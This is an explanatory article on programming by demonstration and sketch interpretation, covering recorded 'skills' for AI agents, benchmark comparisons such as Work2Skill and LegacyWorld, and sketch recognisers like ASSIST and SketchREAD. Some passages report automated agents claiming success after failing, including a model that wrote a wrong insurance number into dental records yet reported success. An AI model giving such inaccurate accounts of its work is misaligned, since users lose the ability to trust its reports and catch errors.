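CoScripter recorded tasks on websites as a plain list of steps that people could read and change. This dealt with much of the distrust, but not with errors during a run. CoScripter interpreted each line by rules of thumb, and one wrong step in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong. It would then report that the script had completed successfully. Lau observed that few users watched closely enough to notice.

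The 99% figure looks worse for long procedures. In *Work2Skill*'s recordings of everyday office tasks, people took about 32 actions per task. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 32 actions without a mistake only about 72% of the time. It can often recover from a wrong click, but not from wiping a disk.

Users also weighed the trouble of teaching and supervising a system against the work it saved. For a quick edit, they thought doing the job by hand was faster than switching to SMARTedit. Several CoScripter users said finding the right script took longer than doing the task.

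### Recording a task for a language model

OpenAI announced Record & Replay on June 18, 2026, in a post that Times of AI quoted, and Anthropic's Record a Skill followed about a month later. Both companies call the written instructions generated from a recording a "skill".

OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes how to teach a task to Codex, the company's agent. The user gives Codex some context, approves the recording, does the task on a Mac and stops the recording. Codex then drafts a skill that covers when to use it, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. To use the skill, the user starts a new conversation and supplies whatever has changed, such as the file to upload or the dates for a report. Codex can do the job through a browser or a connection to another program instead of repeating the original clicks.

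Anthropic's version also records the user's voice. Anthropic explains that if the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes a change to that skill instead of a new one. This could be a convenient way to correct a skill, but a user who records an unusual case needs to check that the proposal doesn't turn the exception into the normal procedure.

A recording can last about ten minutes. If time runs out, Claude receives the recording as if the user had clicked "Done", so the recording of a long task may lack its final checks. Anthropic keeps some screenshots afterwards but not the video or audio, so if the user explained aloud why she skipped a step and the explanation didn't make it into the skill, nobody can go back and listen to it.

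Language models remove some of Lau's obstacles. A model doesn't cross out candidates one by one, so a single slip in the demonstration no longer leaves it with nothing, and it can often recognize the slip. It can also cope with a pop-up message. The user can read the result and change a sentence without recording the task again, and OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* promises an "inspectable, editable skill". But failures are arguably harder to notice. When no candidate fit the examples, SMARTedit stopped, so the user knew that something was wrong. A language model will usually write a fluent skill even from a confusing recording.

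OpenAI's and Anthropic's recordings still lack the information that was missing from SmallStar's. OpenAI advises users to name the inputs that may vary, which addresses the problem of fixed and changing values. It also tells them to add "hidden preferences" afterwards, such as naming conventions, field defaults and decision points. The decision points are the silent conditions. OpenAI also tells users to stop recording before they start unrelated cleanup. Anthropic suggests that users talk while recording, which serves the same purpose as the remarks that Turvy accepted.

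So both companies rely on the user to describe the missing part. This is more flexible than Halbert's form, since an ordinary sentence can express "the longest document in the folder" or "anything that isn't red". But the form had the advantage of listing the alternatives, so a user who had never thought about the difference between "Treaty" and "the first document" would see both on the screen. An invitation to mention hidden preferences only helps with those the user is aware of.

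### How recorded skills do on changed tasks

*Work2Skill* (October 2026), the largest published comparison, collected 350 recordings of people doing computer tasks. Of these, 64 show everyday and office tasks from the MyPCBench benchmark, and 286 show general desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified. Recordings that left out key operations or ended in the wrong state were discarded, so the collection contains few of the slips that real users make.

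An agent then wrote a skill from each recording. While writing, it could read the action log, open individual screenshots and rewatch parts of the video. If the evidence didn't settle something, its instructions required it to include a check for the later agent or state the limitation. The writing agent never tried out the skill.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller Qwen models did the tasks with and without these skills. The skills raised average scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100 on MyPCBench and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on the OSWorld tasks. But the models were tested on the same tasks that people had demonstrated, so a skill that copied every value from the recording, including the ones that should vary, could still have done well.

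The researchers therefore made a changed version of each of the 64 MyPCBench tasks and called the set "Jitter". In one, a flight booking has a new destination, date and seat preference. The models used the old skills without any new recordings.

| Model | Same task, no skill | Same task, with skill | Changed task, no skill | Changed task, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 85.27 | 73.45 | 81.75 |
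| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 86.20 | 83.30 | 87.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 | 44.56 | 42.94 | 51.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 34.11 | 27.80 | 36.25 |

The gains on the changed tasks ranged from 3.93 to 8.64 points. Averaged over the four models, the skills added 7.8 points on the repeated tasks and 7.3 on the changed ones. Nearly all of the benefit carried over, which is good evidence that the skills describe a procedure rather than just replay one.

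The result is less impressive if we count only the tasks a model completed in full. With the skills, GPT-5.5 completed 31 of the 64 repeated tasks, up from 15, and 30 of the 64 changed tasks, up from 24. The other three models gained about as many on the changed tasks as on the repeated ones, but only four to seven tasks each. Even the best of them, Opus 4.8 with a skill, completed only 35 of the 64 changed tasks.

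Jitter also tests only some of the ambiguities. Each changed task comes with a written instruction that gives the new requirements, including where to fly and when. The agent that wrote the skills also had the original written instruction, so it didn't have to infer the goal from the recording. The test therefore shows that these skills can treat a destination as a variable, but it doesn't cover cases like the heavy parcel, where the person would have acted differently for a reason that appears in neither the recording nor the request.

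Results depend heavily on how well a system interprets the recording. ShowUI-Aloha's instructions came from the same recordings, but all four models scored lower on the OSWorld tasks with them than with no instructions. When the researchers had the smallest model write the skills and GPT-5.5 carry them out, the gain on MyPCBench fell from 10.54 points to 1.08.

What the recorder captures also matters. In a separate test with GPT-5.5, the researchers removed the screenshots, the descriptions of on-screen controls or the record of keystrokes, one at a time. Each removal lowered the average score by 5 to 11 points. It also lowered the share of complete successes by 14 to 22 percentage points, with the largest drop when the keystrokes were missing.

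*UI-Mate* (2026), from a team at Tencent, reports a bigger effect. Its agent breaks a demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal and a sign that it is complete, and sees the details of only the current one. If the live screen differs from the demonstration, the agent follows the screen. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the full-success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%.

Here too, the agent was given a demonstration of the same task it had to do, from a stronger agent that had already completed it. Human annotators had finished incomplete demonstrations and removed detours such as attempts to recover from errors. They also made sure that the demonstrations didn't give away answers such as data values. The result shows that a clean example helps an agent through a long procedure, but it reveals little about new cases. To study those, the team recorded people doing 45 related but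 different tasks. It has tried ten of these in a pilot and left the systematic evaluation to future work.

*UI-Mate* argues that a demonstration can make an agent more consistent. When a request leaves details open, an agent may fill them in differently on each run, so the same request can succeed one day and fail the next. A demonstration makes the agent more likely to do the task the same way every time. This helps if the agent has understood the demonstration correctly, but if it has mistaken the broken-printer day for the normal procedure, it will reliably repeat that mistake.

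### Recordings against written instructions

Being better than no instructions is a low bar for a recording, because someone who wants to delegate a task could also write down how to do it. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings with written instructions on 28 Windows tasks. Many of the tasks used old business software, for example to add a patient to a dental practice's records or set up a payroll. For each task, people who knew it wrote step-by-step instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another set from a single screen recording of an expert doing the task correctly. Six models then followed both sets.

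Reintjes and colleagues checked the files and databases after each run, which let them distinguish correct completions, failures that left the data intact, and runs that left errors in the data, whether or not the model reported success. The table gives the first and third categories as percentages of the 28 tasks.

| Model | Correct, written instructions | Correct, from recording | Harmful or wrong, written instructions | Harmful or wrong, from recording |
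|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 50.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 53.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 | 46.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 25.0 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 | 10.7 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The instructions from recordings were clearly worse for the four models that completed a fair number of tasks. Each of the four completed five to eight fewer tasks with them, and Opus 4.6 dropped from 22 to 14. Each model tried each task only once with each set of instructions, so a difference of one or two tasks could be chance, but a drop this large in all four models probably isn't. The other two models completed so few tasks with either set that we can't learn much about the instructions from their results.

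Part of the drop may come from the recordings, which showed the screen and highlighted the mouse clicks but had no log of the keyboard. Reintjes and colleagues note that such a video can miss keyboard shortcuts, messages that appear only briefly, and things the expert takes for granted about the job. Part may also come from how Gemini read the videos, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The recordings in *Work2Skill* were richer, and its results suggest that a keyboard log would have helped. Newer models would probably do better with both kinds of instructions.

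The comparison also favored the recordings in one respect, because Gemini received each task's parameters and an example of the expected response along with the video, and had to reconstruct only the steps. In ordinary use, a person who records a task once may supply neither the parameters nor an example.

The rate of harmful or wrong results hardly changed. Where the instructions from a recording were inadequate, the models mostly got stuck or gave up without damaging anything, which wastes time but is easy to notice. However, the errors that Lau saw in CoScripter still occur with both kinds of instructions. In one run, a model added a new patient to the dental records and reported success. The new record looked plausible, but one of the insurance numbers in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Reintjes and colleagues caught the error because they compared the database before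 and after the run, which few people who hand over a routine chore will do.

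## What does a drawing leave open, and what does it say by accident?

A recording shows what someone did but not why, while a sketch often shows only how things should look at the end. Suppose a man wants a household robot to set a place for dinner, so he draws the place setting on a tablet. Before the robot can pick up a fork, it has to work out which marks represent a fork, which real fork he means, and whether he cares exactly where it goes.

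### From the stroke to the object

A drawing can be ambiguous even at the lowest level, where software has to decide whether a mark is a point, a polyline (a chain of straight segments) or a polygon (a closed chain). Avola, Caschera and colleagues (2010) study this level in *Classifying and resolving ambiguities in sketch-based interaction* and name three causes of ambiguity: people draw inaccurately, they only approximate the real thing, and they delete or go over parts of the sketch.

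All three could turn up in the man's drawing. He draws a napkin with four strokes, and the last one stops just short of the first, so the shape could be a careless square or an open line. His plate comes out oval, perhaps because his hand slipped, he pictured a round plate from an angle, or the plate is oval. He goes over the fork twice, which might be a correction, emphasis or a second fork. Avola, Caschera and colleagues (2007) had earlier watched a group of people draw and listed a further cause, the person's indecision, in *Ambiguities in Sketch-Based Interfaces*.

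Software can get the geometry right and still fail to identify what a shape stands for. Alvarado and Davis note that a circle in a mechanical engineer's sketch may be a wheel or a pin joint, a pivot that holds parts together while letting them turn. In the man's sketch, a circle may be a plate, a coaster or a glass seen from above.

Arrows have even more uses:

- An arrow from the glass to the corner of the table may mean "move it there".
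- A curved arrow around a cup may mean "turn it so the handle faces right".
- An arrow from the plate to the fork may mean "put the plate down first".
- An arrow that starts in empty space and ends at the glass may mean "this one" or just "look here".

An arrow that clearly shows movement can still leave its direction unclear. On a flat drawing of a three-dimensional kitchen, an arrow pointing up the page could mean "lift it" or "push it towards the back". Kurata (2007), in *Arrow Symbols*, blamed the versatility of arrows for the difficulty computers had with sketched diagrams. People usually manage better. Tversky, Zacks and colleagues, in *Lines, blobs, crosses and arrows*, found that people build diagrams from a small stock of simple figures, which others interpret appropriately in context. But that context is mostly knowledge of the drawing's subject, which the drawing itself doesn't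 contain.

It can also be unclear how the parts of a drawing relate to each other. Caschera, Ferri and Grifoni (2017), in *From Modal to Multimodal Ambiguities*, describe several kinds of structural ambiguity that drawings share with sentences. A "Tibetan history teacher" may teach Tibetan history or come from Tibet, and the role of a part in a drawing can be unclear in the same way. A label between two shapes can belong to either, so if the man writes "warm" between the plate and the cup, the robot could heat the wrong one. Software can't resolve this by learning more of the grammar of diagrams because, as Futrelle observes in *Ambiguity in Visual Language Theory and its Role in Diagram Parsing*, any grammar broad enough to cover a wide range of diagrams will give several structures for the same diagram.

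Once the robot has decided that a small circle is a glass, it still has to choose a glass from the cupboard. As with Halbert's "Treaty" document, the man might mean a particular glass, such as his usual one, or any clean glass.

Position and shape are harder to judge because they can be the whole message or irrelevant. In *Towards a Computational Model of Sketching*, Forbus, Ferguson and Usher describe a system they built for military planners who talked while they drew. If a planner asked for a stretch of difficult terrain, the system used the pen stroke as the terrain's exact boundary. For a town or a military unit, it used the stroke only to set the size and position of a standard symbol. The same stroke could serve for either, so the system needed the spoken command to determine whether the shape mattered.

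Finally, the man's table already has things on it that he hasn't drawn. Caschera and colleagues call a missing element a gap. Their example is the sentence "Perot knows a richer man than Trump", which could continue with "is" or "knows" and would mean something different with each. If a vase is on the table but not in the sketch, the gap has at least three possible meanings. The man may want the robot to take the vase away, he may want it exactly where it is and not have bothered to draw it, or he may not care, in which case the robot can push it aside to make room.

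### What nobody can leave out of a drawing

Drawings also have the opposite fault. "Put the fork beside the plate" gives neither a side nor a distance. The man can say this but can't draw it, because his fork has to go on one side of the plate, and there will be some gap between them. If he draws both to scale, he has also fixed how long the fork is compared with the plate. (A photograph of the wanted scene, which some robots take as their goal, would add the pattern on the plate.)

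In *Spatial Inclusion and Analogy for Set Membership*, Stenning and Oberlander (1994) write that a sentence can settle all, some or none of the spatial details of a scene, but a picture makes us settle them "whether we care to or not". They call this property specificity and trace the idea to the philosopher George Berkeley, who noticed that a drawn triangle always has particular angles, while the word "triangle" covers every kind.

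A drawing specifies many details at once. A place setting with a plate, fork, knife, glass and napkin has 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs of objects, and the drawing shows a direction and a distance for each pair. The person who drew it may care about three or four of them. A drawing also fixes the number of objects. If someone asks for a glass within reach of the armchair and a glass within reach of the sofa, one glass on a table between them might do, but a drawing has to show either one glass or two.

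*Implementing Logics in Diagrams* (Stenning and Oberlander, 1992) uses a stricter definition. A way of drawing is "primitively specific" if every drawing made in it fits exactly one possible situation. Most real diagrams are looser because their users have agreed to ignore some features, such as the distances between stations on a subway map, which aren't to scale. Even so, there may be no single drawing that covers exactly the set of situations someone has in mind.

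Shimojima, in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, uses a table of six printers and six functions to show how much a drawing can make someone specify beyond what they know. A circle in a cell means the printer has the function, and a blank means it doesn't. Suppose someone knows only that exactly two printers have the first function. To put this in the table, they have to choose one of 15 possible pairs, then choose a circle or a blank for each of the other 30 cells, which gives 2^30 combinations. They therefore have to pick one of 15 × 2^30, or about 16 billion, tables that all fit what they know.

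The printer table has a rule for blanks, so anyone who knows the rule can see when a printer lacks a function. A sketch of a dinner table has no such rule, so the missing vase is ambiguous.

This forced detail also makes diagrams useful. Someone who enters the functions of three printers in a diagram, one printer at a time, can then see that none of them has the second function without having to infer it. Shimojima calls such a conclusion a "free ride". In the same way, if the fork goes to the left of the plate and the glass to the right, the robot can read from the sketch that the fork goes to the left of the glass.

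A drawing can show every stated fact correctly and still imply something false. Suppose there are four people and four committees, and each person sits on a different three of the committees. Any three committees then have a member in common, but nobody sits on all four. Someone might draw each committee as a circle, with circles overlapping wherever the committees share a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) explains the resulting error using Helly's theorem, which implies that if every three of the four circles share some area, all four must. The drawing therefore wrongly shows that someone sits on all four committees.

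### "Not", "or", "any" and "unless"

A plain picture shows one situation, so it is hard to draw words like "or" and "unless", which cover several situations at once or refer to one that shouldn't happen.

"Not" is hard to draw. If someone sketching a goal for a robot wants no knife, they can leave it out, but the sketch would look the same if they had forgotten it. They could draw a knife and cross it out, but the robot might then take the cross to mean "don't put a knife here", "take away the knife that is here" or "I drew this by mistake".

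A drawing meant as "or" is easily read as "and". If he would accept a wine glass or a tumbler and draws both, the robot will probably put out both. Two separate sketches could show alternatives, place settings for two people, or the table before and after. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks how anyone could take a picture of the information that "it is either raining or not raining".

To represent any triangle, geometry teachers draw a single irregular one, so that nobody relies on its having equal sides. This works because the students know that the proof mustn't use the accidental features of the drawing. But a robot doesn't automatically know that the fork in a sketch stands for any fork.

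"Unless" combines several of these problems. The man would find it easier to write "put out a wine glass unless a child is sitting there" than to draw it. A drawing would need one picture of an adult with a wine glass, another of a child without one, and some way to show that which picture applies depends on who is in the chair.

People who share a notation can avoid some of these problems. Army planners use broad red arrows to show routes that units could take. Forbus and colleagues reproduce one, drawn by an officer, that splits into several heads. Anyone who knows the notation would see alternative routes the units might take, but other readers might see an order to split up.

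Such conventions work best for single objects, as when a square stands for any plate. They are much harder to apply to relations between objects, as Stenning and Oberlander show with a chessboard. Suppose we draw a pawn and agree that its position shows only which half of the board it is on. This works until we add a second piece in the same half. The drawing now shows which of the two is nearer the edge, and the reader has to know to ignore this. If only some pieces stand exactly where we drew them, the reader needs a list of the relations that count. That list would be much like a written description of the position, which would make the drawing unnecessary.

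Stenning and Oberlander were confident that experiments would show that such pictures aren't worth the words needed to explain them, but they reported no experiments. There is a little evidence that less specific systems are harder to learn. *Information enforcement and learning with interactive graphical systems* compared graphics for teaching logic, and students had more trouble with the conventions of the least specific system. According to the study, though, specificity is probably not much use as a guideline for designing teaching software.

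In practice, people talk while they draw. Forbus and colleagues note that speech can identify what someone is drawing and which spatial relationships are essential. The researchers were surprised that most of the military personnel didn't want the system to recognize hand-drawn symbols for units. The personnel found it easier to name the unit aloud and use the pen only to show its place and size.

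### The sketch of the laid table

The man's sketch has a rectangle with a large circle in the middle and a smaller circle inside that. A fork with three tines is to the left of the circles. A straight line for the knife is to the right, twice as far from the circles as the fork is. A small circle is above the knife. He has not drawn the vase of flowers or the pile of letters that are also on the real table.

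If someone went through the drawing with him, he might answer like this:

| In the sketch | What he says about it | What happens if the robot takes it differently |
|---|---|---|
| Fork to the left of the plate | Meant | The fork ends up on the right |
| Rectangle around everything | Meant, as a place mat | The robot takes it for the tabletop and puts the plate in the middle of the table, out of reach |
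| Small circle inside the large one | Meant, as the rim of the plate | The robot puts a soup bowl on the plate |
| Three tines on the fork | Incidental | The robot passes over the dinner forks, which have four, and brings a cake fork |
| Wider gap beside the knife | Incidental | The robot copies the lopsided spacing |
| A glass above the knife | Meant | The robot takes the circle for a side plate |
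| The kind of glass | Undecided, because he may open some wine | He gets a wine glass with his water, or a tumbler with his wine |

He'd add that the vase can stand anywhere on the table but the letters should be removed. Neither is in the sketch, so no single rule for missing objects would give him what he wants. Removing everything that isn't drawn would take away the vase, and leaving it all alone would keep the letters on the table while he eats.

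If the robot gets the fork's side right, six features still have two possible readings each and two missing objects have three possible readings each, which makes 2^6 × 3^2 = 576 combinations. Only two fit what he has in mind, and they differ in the reading of the glass.

Most of the 576 are silly, and a robot that knows how people eat would reject them. It would bring a dinner fork, even out the gaps, and probably clear away the letters. But the same knowledge can mislead it. If the man is left-handed and prefers his fork on the right, he'll draw it there on purpose. A robot that relies on custom may treat that as a mistake, like the uneven gap, and move the fork to the left.

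The kind of glass is a different problem, because he has no preference for the robot to discover. He does have one about the knife. The straight line doesn't show which way the blade faces, but if someone asked, he'd say at once that it should face the plate. If the robot asks about the wine before he has made up his mind, he may pick something just to be done with the question.

### When the vagueness is deliberate

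Many designers want a drawing to leave some decisions open. Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes Petra, an architecture student designing a school. She started with six separate classrooms, which seemed too small to do much with. She combined them into L-shapes, and then saw that these also put neighbouring grades together, which suited her ideas about teaching. Software that treated the six classrooms as a decision would have kept a plan she was about to abandon.

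Vinod Goel tested a related idea in *Sketches of Thought* (1995) by comparing designers working freehand with designers using MacDraw, a drawing program that produced clean shapes. Designers moved to a different idea more often when they used a pencil, and were more likely to keep refining the same one when they used MacDraw. Goel argued that the ambiguity of a freehand sketch helps because the designer can see a new idea in old marks. That is plausible, but a pencil and a 1980s drawing program also differ in other ways, including how quickly someone can try something and throw it away.

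Groups also use vagueness. Caschera and colleagues cite research on creative work in which people use an ambiguous proposal to negotiate what they mean and to find problems before they refine it. For example, two architects can agree to a blob marked "entrance" and debate the doors later.

Mark Gross and Ellen Yi-Luen Do concluded in *Ambiguous Intentions* (1996) that design software should recognize drawings but also record how vague or imprecise the person meant to be, and keep this visible on the screen. Tidying up a drawing too early loses information. Suppose the man draws the glass as a faint, broken circle because he hasn't decided about the wine. A program that replaces it with a crisp circle labeled "wine glass" removes the only sign of his doubt, and anyone who opens the file later will think he had decided.

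But to put down a fork, a robot has to open its gripper at one particular spot, even if the man would have accepted anywhere within a couple of inches. Caschera and colleagues face a similar problem with their software, which interprets speech and drawing together. They say it is usually better to manage ambiguities than to prevent them, but their system still ends with a module that selects a single interpretation, because the computer needs one to respond to.

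These demands conflict less than they seem to, because the robot doesn't have to settle everything when it first sees the sketch. It can lay the mat, plate and fork while the man thinks about the wine. If it needs a detail he didn't specify, such as the exact gap beside the fork, it can choose a sensible value and record that it made the choice. Otherwise, a gap it chose for one dinner may become a rule it follows at every later dinner.

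How long the robot should wait depends on how serious a mistake would be. If it puts the fork an inch too far to the left, the user can move it, but if it decides that letters missing from the drawing should be thrown away, he may not find out until the bin has been emptied.

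## How do programs decide what a sketch means, and how often are they right?

The man could lay the table himself in the time it would take the robot to ask about every circle and gap in his sketch, so a useful program has to interpret most of the marks without asking. Early systems did this for subjects with a small set of standard symbols, such as machines and circuits, where a circle can mean only a few things.

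### ASSIST

Alvarado and Davis (2001), in *Resolving Ambiguities to Create a Natural Computer-Based Sketching Environment*, describe ASSIST, a program they built at MIT for mechanical engineers. In one example, a user draws a car on a hill. The car has a closed outline for its body, two circles for wheels, and smaller circles for the pin joints that attach them. An "x" fixes the hill in place, and a downward arrow that touches nothing stands for gravity. When the user taps "Run", a simulator rolls the car down the hill.

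The user never picks a symbol from a menu, so ASSIST has to tell the wheels from the joints. It goes through three steps after every pen stroke:

1. Recognition. Small routines look for every shape the strokes could form. The circle routine averages the positions of all the points on a stroke and checks that each point is roughly the same distance from that average. A circle could be a solid round part (such as a wheel), a pin joint, or a loop that selects the objects inside it. ASSIST keeps all three readings.
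2. Reasoning. ASSIST scores the readings using rules of thumb about how people draw and how machines fit together. People usually finish one object before starting the next, so a reading scores higher if its strokes came one after another. A reading that needs fewer parts also scores higher, which makes a closed outline a car body instead of several connected rods. A small circle on top of a body is more likely to be a joint than another wheel.
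3. Resolution. ASSIST accepts the reading with the highest score, discards all the readings that conflict with it, and repeats this until there are none left. Suppose four strokes could be four rods or the sides of a square. If the highest score goes to reading the left-hand stroke as a rod, the square is ruled out, because it needs that stroke too.

ASSIST gives each reading a score with two parts. For the first part, it ranks the readings by the general rules and spreads them evenly over a scale from 0 to 10. The second part reflects the user's reactions and runs from −11 to 11. It starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever a new stroke fits the reading. An explicit acceptance or rejection moves the score by 11, so it outweighs the general rules. If the user presses "Try Again", ASSIST drops the reading and lists the alternatives in order.

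ASSIST can revise its interpretation of a sketch because it keeps the other readings. The same few strokes may turn into a gear or a ball-and-socket joint, depending on what the user draws next. But the longer a shape stays unchanged, the stronger its reading becomes, because ASSIST treats continued drawing as a sign that the user is satisfied. Someone who hasn't noticed a mistake will also keep drawing. Peridot's users approved wrong rules even when prompted to confirm them, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence that a reading is right.

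To make mistakes easier to notice, ASSIST redraws the sketch as it has interpreted it, for instance by replacing the wavy outline of the car with straight blue lines. Alvarado and Davis tested this on eleven people from their own laboratory, two of whom had designed machines. The participants drew several devices on paper, including a scale and a circuit breaker, and then drew them again with ASSIST on a tablet. They said that it usually interpreted their drawings correctly, but the paper gives no accuracy figure. They drew more slowly and carefully than on paper, and their most common complaint was that the redrawing shifted their lines slightly, which made accurate drawing difficult. For the next version, the researchers kept the user's strokes where they were and changed only their colour.

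When ASSIST made a mistake, the right reading was often not among its candidates, so better scoring wouldn't have helped. It could also identify every part correctly and still produce something the user didn't want. The car wobbled down the hill because the user had drawn the axles slightly off-centre, and ASSIST copied this incidental feature into the simulation.

### SketchREAD

Alvarado's next system, SketchREAD, addressed the problem of missing candidates. It recognizes symbols from written descriptions of their parts (Alvarado, *Multi-Domain Sketch Understanding*, 2004). An arrow, for example, is a long line with two shorter lines of equal length meeting one end at acute angles. To use SketchREAD for a new subject, someone writes new descriptions instead of new code.

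In the family trees that Alvarado used as a test, a four-sided shape stands for a man and an ellipse for a woman. Suppose someone draws a son as a square with a slight bend in the top edge. The software that first processes the stroke splits it into five straight lines. No symbol in a family tree has five lines, so a program that relied on this result would not recognize the shape. SketchREAD goes back to the stroke and tries to fit it with two, three or four lines. Four lines fit less closely than five, but they form the symbol for a man, so SketchREAD can accept them.

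It weighs such choices with a Bayesian network, a set of statements whose probabilities affect one another. A low-level statement might be "the user meant this stroke as a line", and a higher-level one "the user meant these three lines as a ground symbol". The network uses measurements of the strokes as evidence, such as how far a stroke departs from a straight line and how close two lines are to parallel. The higher-level statements provide context, so a crooked stroke is more likely to be a line if a likely symbol needs a line there.

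Alvarado gives an example from circuit diagrams. The ground symbol includes a stack of parallel lines, each shorter than the last, and the first two look exactly like the symbol for a battery.

| What the user has drawn | Probability of a battery | Probability of a ground symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean lines | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Three clean lines | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Three lines, the second and third slightly messy | 0.10 | 0.94 |
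| Three lines, the second slightly messy and the third very messy | 0.91 | 0.03 |

After two lines, the battery looks complete and the ground symbol has barely begun, yet they are equally likely because the probabilities are about what the user intends to draw, and the user may not have finished. A third line makes the ground symbol much more likely, and since that symbol accounts for all three lines, there is little reason left to suppose a battery. (The two probabilities don't have to add up to one because the network treats them as separate statements.) If the second and third lines are slightly messy, the context is enough for the network to still treat both as almost certainly lines. But if the third stroke is very messy, the context isn't enough, and the battery becomes the more likely reading.

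A stroke may also belong to more than one possible symbol. To combine these, SketchREAD uses a formula called noisy-OR:

P(the user meant this part) = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × …)

Each symbol the user intends has its own q, the chance that the user would leave this part out of that symbol. If the part is required, q is 0, so the part is certain if the user intends even one symbol that requires it. Alvarado set q to 0.5 for optional parts. If the user intended two symbols and the part was optional in both, the part's probability would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

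Alvarado also had to estimate how common each symbol was before seeing any strokes. These priors were guesses, but when she multiplied all the priors for circuit symbols by ten, the accuracy didn't change. It depended on how common the symbols were compared with one another.

To test SketchREAD, ten people drew their own family trees and ten others drew 80 circuits. They used a tablet that showed only their own strokes, so they couldn't adapt their drawing to what the program recognized. On the family trees, SketchREAD identified 77% of the symbols correctly. A version that never used context to revise its first guesses got 50%, so these revisions removed just over half of the errors. The biggest gain was on the arrows from parents to children, where accuracy rose from 32% to 73%. But at 77% overall, about eight of the 34 symbols in an average tree would still be wrong.

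On circuits, SketchREAD got 62% of the symbols right and made 17% fewer errors than the simpler version. It found all four alternating-current sources in the drawings but also reported 38 that weren't there. It recognized only 7% of the transistors. Even these results needed some human help. People often drew several circuit symbols in one stroke, which SketchREAD couldn't handle, so Alvarado split those strokes by hand first. She concluded that the accuracy was still too low for most practical uses, especially on complicated sketches.

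### Lists, repeats and interruptions

Mankoff and Abowd argue in *Error Correction Techniques for Handwriting* that recognition software will always make some errors, so researchers should also study how people correct them. *Proposal of a model and architecture for handling ambiguity in recognition-based input* (Mankoff, 1999) surveys the methods in use at the time and shows some of them in Burlap, a program that turns sketches of buttons and scroll bars into working ones. A small shape drawn next to text could be a checkbox or a radio button (which allows only one choice from a group), so Burlap opens a menu where the user picks the one they meant.

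Designers have to decide when a list of alternative guesses appears and what it shows. On the Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer from Apple, the user double-clicked a misread word to open a menu of other guesses, with the original handwriting at the bottom. Pegasus, a program that tidied up geometric drawings, showed the alternative lines in place on the drawing. The user could click on one, or accept the top guess by continuing to draw.

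A list of possible interpretations helps only if it includes the right one. Some interpretations are also hard to present to users. When a Burlap user tries to group three radio buttons, the program may be unable to determine whether the group should include two of them or all three. Its menu offers "separate", "sequence:2" and "sequence:3", labels that are probably clearer to programmers than to other users.

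The user can also repeat the input, but this can make matters worse. Mankoff cites research on speech recognition in which people spoke more clearly the second time, as they would for a human listener, which made their speech harder for the software to match with normal speech. Switching to another method, such as typing the word, or fixing only the wrong part is often better. If the software writes "glass" for "glasses", adding two letters is easier than repeating the sentence.

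A program can also choose a reading without involving the user. It can reject guesses below a certain probability, apply rules about context, or use a record of its past mistakes. To make such a record, Mankoff wrote each letter of the alphabet 25 times on a PalmPilot, another handheld computer. The device recognized every "e", but it read "k" as "e" 8% of the time and "l" as "e" 3%. If the three letters were equally common, an "e" on the screen would be right about 90% of the time.

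The program still has to decide when to interrupt. Mankoff points out that constant checking makes no sense if the recognizer is usually right. The proposal describes an approach by Eric Horvitz, which weighs how reliable the recognizer is, what the user is doing and whether this is a good time to interrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that answering a question takes three seconds and undoing a mistake takes twenty. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a mistake is above 3/20, or 15%. For a robot that might throw away someone's letters, asking would be worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake were much lower.

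### SketchDynamics

ASSIST, SketchREAD and Burlap could recognize only the symbols that someone had described to them. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text or code, doesn't need those descriptions. *SketchDynamics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one to turn rough storyboards into short explanatory animations. The user draws a few frames, adding short notes if they want, and the model writes code for Manim, a program for making animated diagrams.

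Li and colleagues developed the system in three stages, each with eight new participants from a university. In the first stage, each person used a mouse and basic shapes to make three animations on subjects of their choice, such as traffic rules or the movements of planets. The participants judged five of the 24 results to be failures: a block bouncing between walls, a path through a maze, falling rain, a bouncing ball and a grid that warps.

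The model could often interpret marks that no designer had defined in advance. Participants drew arrows, numbered the steps or added faint outlines to show where an object would end up. Seven of the eight said they had their own ways of showing movement.

The model tended to keep the meaning of a drawing and tidy up its shape. One participant drew a wobbly sine curve and was happy to get a smooth one. Another drew a precise path and complained that the animation "ignored the exact angle I drew". The model probably treated both the wobble and the angle as careless drawing, but the angle was deliberate. ASSIST made the opposite mistake by reproducing the car's off-centre axles exactly.

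For the second stage, the researchers told the model to ask about ambiguities that would significantly affect the animation. It had four types of question, for increasingly ambiguous drawings:

| Type of question | When the model asks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | It has a good guess about a vague mark | Is this line the path of the movement? |
| Multiple choice | The mark could mean several things | Does the curved arrow mean "rotate", or is it decoration? |
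| Missing value | The action is clear but an important number is missing | How long should the ball take to travel along the path? |
| Text or upload | The symbol is too abstract to interpret | Can you describe this shape or upload a picture of it? |

Users could compare animated previews when answering multiple-choice questions. The system stored their answers so that they didn't have to answer the same questions again when they edited the same sketch.

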